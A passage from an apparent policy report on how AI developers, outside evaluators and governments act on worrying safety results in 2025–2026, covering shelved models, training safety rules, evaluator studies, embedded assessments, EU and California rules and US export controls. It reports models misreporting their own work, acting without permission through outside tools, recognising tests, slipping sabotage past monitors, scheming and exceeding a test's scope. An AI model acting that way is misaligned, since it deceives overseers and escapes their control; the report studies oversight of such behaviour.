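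These are fair reasons, but they depend partly on Astra behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the signs that the model recognises evaluations. OpenAI had no published rule for how much harder a model could become to monitor before the company would hold it back. It took the trend seriously and kept investigating, but the result did not change the launch.

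### Stopping without a published trigger

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI dropped the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was due in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, in October 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

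Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company scrapped the release because the model was not reliable enough to release safely. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

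No threshold in the Preparedness Framework covered this, because the framework tracks abilities and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on tendencies. The "bar" it failed to meet was internal. OpenAI had given two hints that such a bar might exist. After the GPT-4o update, it had named deception among the problems that could block a launch, and since August it had required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. From these, an outsider could have guessed that OpenAI might not launch a more deceptive model, but not how much deception would block a launch.

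News outlets also described the action differently. Zeff and Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model, while Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called it a delay. OpenAI planned to focus on making later, more capable models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To customers, this looked much like a delay of a month or so, although the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was final.

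The announcement came during the training pause that had begun on 20 September. OpenAI had paused training because of a security incident, but it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results.

The comparison with GPT-4o is encouraging. OpenAI let good figures outweigh testers' unease in 2025, but in 2026 it gave up a more capable model close to launch because of how the model behaved. By then it had better tests for deception and unauthorised actions, and the July incident had shown what such behaviour could lead to. These probably explain the change more than the promise made after GPT-4o does, although the promise may have made it easier for staff to object.

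Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was even less connected to a particular result. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It would wait at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

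Neither of the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy applied, because the company had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. By delaying anyway, Anthropic did more than its published rule required, nine months after giving up a broader promise to pause. Supporters of flexible policies can fairly cite this as good judgement without a binding rule. But a voluntary delay is also easy to end, and nobody outside the company can say what evidence in January would lead Anthropic to extend it.

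### New rules for training

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, beginning to turn what it had learned over the summer into standing procedures. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an ideal to work towards, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

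The guidelines tie several actions to specific events. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main ones. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all affected runs. Staff were still putting these recommendations into practice in late September.

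The automatic pause would have fixed only part of the problem that appeared on 20 September. Someone began checking that alert within minutes, so a rule about unanswered alerts might not have stopped the job any sooner. A rule that stopped the job unless a person cleared it within 30 minutes would have stopped it sooner.

The guidelines also change who can block a run. Before a run, a team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Each of them can veto the run, a power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks over releases. The performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run also cover its safety, which gives them a personal reason not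 to approve a weak case.

All these people still work for OpenAI, and the guidelines as reported do not state which test results would make a safety case fail. They specify who decides, by when, and some of the actions to take, but leave people to judge the evidence. It may be right to settle those details first, since a veto is useful even when nobody can agree on a failing score. But three senior people who want the same model finished could all accept a poor argument that it is safe.

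In November, OpenAI described how it extends the same approach to release. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so its alignment matters more.

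日本時事新聞 reports that before that first move, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. They look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, they run more safety tests and review monitors' warnings from internal use. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers.

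The staged reviews give OpenAI more chances to act on a bad result. In April 2025, testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update just before launch, when OpenAI could only release it or hold it back. A model that fails the first of the new reviews can stay in containment while researchers work on it, which costs the company much less than holding back an update just before launch. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release when the evidence falls short of its standards, but it has not published those standards in a form that would let outsiders predict a review's outcome.

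### What stays out of the record

All these cases come from companies that chose to describe them or could not easily hide them, so they are an unreliable guide to how often developers act on worrying results. Suppose a company gets 40 worrying results in a year, acts on 10 and ignores 30. If it announces 8 of the 10 actions, and outsiders discover only 2 of the 30 results it ignored, the public record will show action in 8 cases out of 10, even though the company acted on only a quarter of its worrying results.

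The public record can also make a company look worse than it is. A developer might retrain a model after a bad test, or abandon it early, and see no reason to tell anyone. A released model usually has a system card, where critics can find an alarming figure and ask why nothing happened, but a shelved model has no comparable document. The public therefore knows more about the weaknesses of GPT-6 Astra, which was released despite them, than about the failings that ended GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain identified two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, but without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it narrowly failed or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests.

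Even a well-documented pause may be partly for show, or partly for reasons unrelated to safety. A company short of computing power loses little by holding back a training run, and one seeking favourable laws may gain from looking careful. There is no evidence that either was true of the pauses in 2026, and OpenAI reported real burdens, though only it can measure them. It wrote on 18 August that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

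OpenAI has made some of its disclosure less dependent on its leaders' discretion. Any employee can propose that the company publish an account of an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI should also publish its conclusions after it investigates a serious case of misaligned behaviour. These rules cover only incidents, so OpenAI could follow them all and never mention a model that it dropped after a bad test result.

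## Do findings by outside evaluators change what companies do?

Outside evaluators publish many of their results, so anyone can look for signs that a company acted on an alarming finding. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors did this for 449 evaluation reports. For 86% of the findings they rated as significant risks, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company linked to the finding.

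### How the study counted responses

Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published the 449 reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which the researchers classed 211 (19%) as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible hazard that developers' own safety frameworks would treat as credible. The companies had therefore already accepted, in general terms, that such hazards matter.

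Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined beforehand. For each of these, the researchers checked whether the company had taken a specific measure in response, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The measure had to be proportionate to the finding, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies met all of these conditions for 25 of the 179 findings.

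These conditions exclude a company that thanks an evaluator and promises to keep improving, because it has not taken a specific measure. They also exclude a company that tightens its filters a week after a critical report without mentioning it, because it has not linked the change to the report.

The researchers also documented some response from policymakers to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

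### Fixes that nobody credits

Companies could have acted on many of the 154 findings without saying so. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused far more attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in the company's tests. If an outside evaluator had reported this weakness in Sol, the improvement would be a good response, but the study's rules would count it as no response unless OpenAI credited the evaluator.

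If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. For the rate to reach 90%, they would have had to quietly deal with about 136. They have reasons to keep quiet, since describing a flaw can help attackers, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own testers missed the flaw or failed to act on it. But adding a line to credit an outsider takes little effort and makes a company look responsive, so silent fixes are unlikely to explain nearly all of the missing responses.

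OpenAI has given such credit when it suited the company. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reports that it fixed them within one business day. Such flaws are unusually easy to respond to, because engineers can identify the faulty part and repair it without delaying anything. If evaluators find that a model tends to deceive people, the company has no such quick repair and may work on the problem for months without being able to say which change addressed it.

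Other replies are harder to classify. On 3 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. OpenAI described the notice publicly, credited the institute, and promised to work with national institutes, evaluators and other developers on safer ways to run high-risk tests. Someone classifying the replies strictly might not count this promise, because it was about how tests are run rather than a safeguard on the model.

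An evaluator can also influence a company before publishing any findings. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, METR (2025) reviewed the experiments OpenAI had used to test whether an attacker could retrain the model to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI improved an experiment as a result, it would have better evidence for its release decision, but a count of new safeguards would not include that improvement.

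Even when a finding gets a lot of attention, it is hard to tell whether it changed what a company did. In early November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report caused concern in the field about how close companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people called for new regulation. At the end of that month, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. METR's estimate may have contributed to the decision, or Anthropic might have postponed the run anyway, and only people inside the company could say which.

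Evaluators' published reports are selective, as companies' own accounts are. The count misses problems that a company fixed before the evaluator could publish them, and findings that a company ignored but a confidentiality agreement kept out of a report. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Given these limits, the 86% is a useful measure of how seldom the public can check a company's response, but a poor estimate of how often companies do nothing. An evaluator can't retest a fix it doesn't know about, and a hospital deciding whether to use a model can't tell whether a weakness has been fixed.

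### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. When deception would help it reach its goal, this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to the public or inside the company.

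Anthropic printed this advice in its system card for the model. It explained that most of what Apollo had seen happened because the early version was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal above all else. Anthropic trained later versions to resist such instructions and released one of them. It acknowledged that it had not run Apollo's full set of tests on the newer versions.

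Anthropic did much of what one would hope for. It published unwelcome advice, named the source, changed the model and explained the change. But its own testers had noticed the same obedience problem, so it might have made the correction without Apollo. Readers also had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the correction had worked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted about two pages on external evaluations in the 122-page card, which also covered Sonnet 4.

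Apollo gave its advice after seeing the results. A rule agreed beforehand could have stated what rate of deception would lead Apollo to advise against deployment, and required Apollo to repeat its tests on the version Anthropic meant to release. Such repeat testing is feasible, since OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

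### Do evaluators say what should follow?

Evaluators usually describe a risk and leave the response to the company. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. The institute has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and are not meant to designate any system as safe. A company therefore can't honestly present a test by the institute as government approval, and a bad result doesn't mean that the government has refused approval.

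METR's proposals are also mainly about measurement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes proposals to assess whether a company's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is accelerating the growth of AI capabilities inside the company. METR does sometimes ask for something specific, as when it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, though this was a request to correct the evidence rather than to change the decision.

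Apollo comes closer to stating a consequence. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that developers must be able to make confidently if they are to continue developing frontier AI safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
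4. Monitors would detect the model's reasoning if it planned to.

By Apollo's reasoning, a developer that can't support one of these claims can't safely continue. The third claim would make a fairly good trigger, because one confirmed attempt would disprove it. The others require more judgement. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the fourth claim holds for GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes got sabotage past the monitors in tests where OpenAI had told it to hide. To work as a decision rule, Apollo's list would need criteria for settling such questions and a deadline for the developer to respond.

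Evaluators have understandable reasons for stopping short of that. They see only part of a company's evidence, they aren't accountable for the consequences of a delay, and most of them need the company's permission to test the next model. If an evaluator demanded a halt after every bad result, the company might replace it with a more agreeable one. But an evaluator can still write down in advance which results would lead it to recommend a delay. The recommendation would only be advice, but the company would find it harder to dismiss as an overreaction to one number.

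Companies treat outside tests as additional evidence. OpenAI says the independent evaluations of GPT-5 supplement those it runs under its Preparedness Framework. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even much deeper access "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### What the access agreements promise

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Such tests tell them little about a company's training or internal use of AI, which is where OpenAI's July 2026 incident began. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while they work in its offices. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal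 systems in March 2026.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to open their companies to outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that by mid-October both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators were discussing whether company staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

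OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce will assess how OpenAI's models behave or how well the company tests and monitors them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor training. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

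| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice (six people, four months) | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | The quoted terms let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access |
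| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (six weeks) | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms restrict publication less than some earlier ones. METR had to submit its review of the gpt-oss experiments to OpenAI for approval. Outside testers of GPT-5 needed approval to publish results from before the launch, and could publish without it only if they ran independent tests on the released model. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the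 agreement.

Even with this right, readers may learn that evidence is missing without learning what it was. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a company considers valuable intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a risk. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

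Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access, and its report will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

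The findings will therefore reach people with the authority to act on them. But the published terms don't require OpenAI or the committee to reply to a finding, set a date for a reply, or name a result that would delay a model. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Since the first assessments focus on training and internal use, the public may hear about a problem only after OpenAI has made the decisions the finding could have influenced.

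Most public criticism has been about evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that employees can help outsiders find their blind spots. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

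The evaluators accept part of the criticism. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, thought OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI ran voluntarily, and considers the evaluators well chosen, but he concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

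Better access would improve the evidence, which can otherwise be too weak to act on. But evaluators had already made the 154 findings in the Belfer study, mostly with much less access than these pilots offer, and more access by itself would not have made a company reply to any of them.

### A duty to reply

Overseers in other industries often have a formal way to follow up on their findings. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with established bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend borrowing formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also find that outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. Casper co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent.

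The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, is a useful comparison because it can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. But when it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. In the bowel-cancer trial described earlier, the steering committee similarly had to tell the ethics committee when it did not follow its advisers' advice.

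This weaker duty suits AI evaluation because evaluators can be wrong. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the science of these tests and the independence of the people who run them. A rule that let any outside evaluator stop a release would give faulty tests too much power, and companies would admit fewer evaluators. If companies only had to give a reasoned answer, they would have to write just a few pages in response to a faulty test.

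An access agreement could include such a rule without any new law. The company might promise to answer each serious finding within 30 days, or before release if that comes sooner, by naming the change it will make or explaining why it will make none. If it makes a change, the evaluator could repeat the test and publish the new result. Sensitive details could go to the board's committee, with a public note confirming the reply. Researchers who repeated the Belfer study a few years later could divide the unanswered findings into those the company fixed, those it disputed and those it ignored.

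## Does any law or government fix the response in advance?

An access agreement can require one company to respond to an evaluator's findings, and a law could require every large developer to act on them. The European Union and California both regulate how developers handle severe risks, but neither specifies what action a developer must take after a particular test result. The US federal government acted against particular models in 2026 without publishing a rule for doing so.

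A law could require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, to set its criteria for acceptable risk before testing a model, or to take a particular action in response to a particular result. Only the last of these duties would give a decision rule the force of law. A developer can publish and follow a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US federal practice in 2026 |
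|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Must write one and give it to the regulator | Yes | No |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes, with penalties | No |
| Set acceptance criteria before testing | Must set measurable tiers, but the deadline depends on the release date | Must describe its thresholds, with no deadline tied to testing | The government keeps its own criteria secret |
| Take a particular action on a particular result | Must not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable | Only what its own framework promises | No published rule |

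### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement published with its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, and OpenAI has written a framework to meet its requirements.

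Developers that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must describe in general terms which safeguards they would need at each tier, and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that attackers get around.

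A developer may then continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not done so, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". However, the developer itself decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the model exceeds that level.

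CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define the tiers beforehand, so that they can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. The Code's timetable may still allow this. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and by then it may already have most of its test results. It can also update the framework later if it includes a changelog explaining how and why. The EU's AI Office must receive the full text within five business days of confirmation, so it could have as little as a week to read a new framework before the launch.

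Even a tier with a numerical threshold leaves developers room for choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. This was the cautious choice, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. A developer that counts refusals as successes will report 70%, and one that counts them as failures will report 40%. If the tier begins at 50%, the model reaches it only under the first method. Martino Lena objects that the Code doesn't require developers to identify such decisions as value judgements.

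Before a release, the Code does require a developer to send the AI Office a report justifying the remaining risk and describing how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues wanted each company to provide something similar, an example of evidence that would change its conclusion. However, the developer writes this list for the regulator after testing, and could fill it with events such as a security breach instead of test results.

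Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It may use these powers after a bad result, but the Code does not commit it to doing so at any particular score. The Office also needs people who can quickly challenge a developer's reasoning. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended in 2025 that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff, and warned that its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines.

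### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards based on its assessments, and reviews those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

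California's legislators let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards and made the companies' promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that writes "we will halt development" can break the law by continuing, a risk it mostly avoids by writing "we may consider halting" instead. Before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development.

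A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This duty is useful because developers have left many revisions partly unexplained, but it lets a company act on a change before explaining it. A company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of the release, so readers might notice something odd before then.

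The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception doesn't excuse a failure to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still face a penalty for breaking it. That matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same promise differently.

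Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company just large enough for the law to cover it takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours. The penalty alone is unlikely to make a company delay an important model, although a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt it much more by damaging its reputation.

Defenders of SB 53 present it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, not as a finished system of control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early and may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and lets public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar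 frameworks. On this view, the missing triggers are a deliberate choice, but in the meantime the law won't stop a dangerous release unless a company's own framework does.

### The companies' compliance documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy these laws. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU Code. OpenAI says in the document that it has set levels of test performance in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. It doesn't publish those levels, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

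The most important difference from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that the compliance document contains no promise to halt development at the top threshold. Its highest tier for cyberattack describes the same ability as the framework's Critical threshold, where OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the compliance document, OpenAI commits only to withholding deployment if the remaining risk is too high, unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also says that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which implies some limit but does not state one.

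OpenAI's clearest promise may therefore fall outside the document that California can most easily enforce. That isn't certain, because OpenAI also says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and a court might read them together. OpenAI says it separates the two because its own practices sometimes go beyond the law and use different definitions.

Anthropic makes a similar division. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. The compliance framework sets out tiers for judging a model's abilities and the company's approach to safeguards. It first covered cyberattack, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and now also lists harmful manipulation. Anthropic's promises to delay development are in the voluntary policy, so the law probably doesn't cover them unless the compliance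 framework repeats them.

Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" once models became more capable or competition grew. Two months later, it openly dropped its voluntary policy's broader promise to pause. That was consistent with SB 53, which requires a company to explain why it weakened a promise but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

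In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

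On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the measure forced Anthropic to take both models off the market. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to exclude every foreign user.

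The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*).

No published rule had linked export controls to evidence that a model was dangerous. The executive order described a voluntary process, and the administration reportedly finished the framework for that process only in early August. Evidence of danger had already been published. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* recounts Anthropic's report that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, discovered thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported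 on 1 July that Anthropic still hadn't learned why the department had imposed the controls.

Observers had to guess the reason for the withdrawal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model but were continuing a feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. The public facts fit either account. If the department had published a trigger beforehand, outsiders could at least have asked whether Fable 5 had met it.

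Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. It said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restriction took effect before the general release, so it disrupted customers less than withdrawing a model they already used. But again no published rule stated what the government had to find before restricting access, or what would end the restriction.

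The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

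The secret text may contain exact thresholds and required responses. Officials have a fair reason to hide some details, because developers could train a model to pass a published test. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which official decides, how long the decision may take and what restrictions could follow. Developers would then know what to prepare for, and the public could see whether officials had treated two companies alike.

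### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in what could happen after an evaluation.

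Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model after an alarming result, but developers would have no federal standard for checking in advance which results are bad enough to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This matters most when an evaluation result is unclear, because the model would stay unreleased until an official decided. If the government could only block releases, the release would go ahead while the official was undecided. The bill would therefore fix the default response in advance, even if it didn't set a pass mark.

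The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so a worrying result could affect the next training run as well as the current release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, giving them a financial reason to act on a warning even without an order. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, and a leading developer may release several models before then.

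As Transformer describes them, all three bills would let the government act on an evaluation result, but none would require it to block a model at a given score.

### Legal triggers and officials' discretion

The events of June are a good argument for writing triggers into law. An official who can hold up a model for unstated reasons can also ask for favours unrelated to its safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, and that these could become a tool for restricting speech. Protect Democracy's lawyer told Marcus that secret criteria invite both corruption and mistakes that openness could have prevented. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block dangerous deployments, but in its June policy proposal it also called for protections against "overbroad discretion".

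A legal trigger would also bind a developer's domestic rivals. Companies justify many of the exceptions in their frameworks by saying that stopping alone would put them at a competitive disadvantage. That excuse is much weaker if every American developer has to stop at the same point, but it would still have some force because foreign developers would remain outside the law. RANE, a risk-analysis company, thinks the federal restrictions could already give Chinese competitors an advantage.

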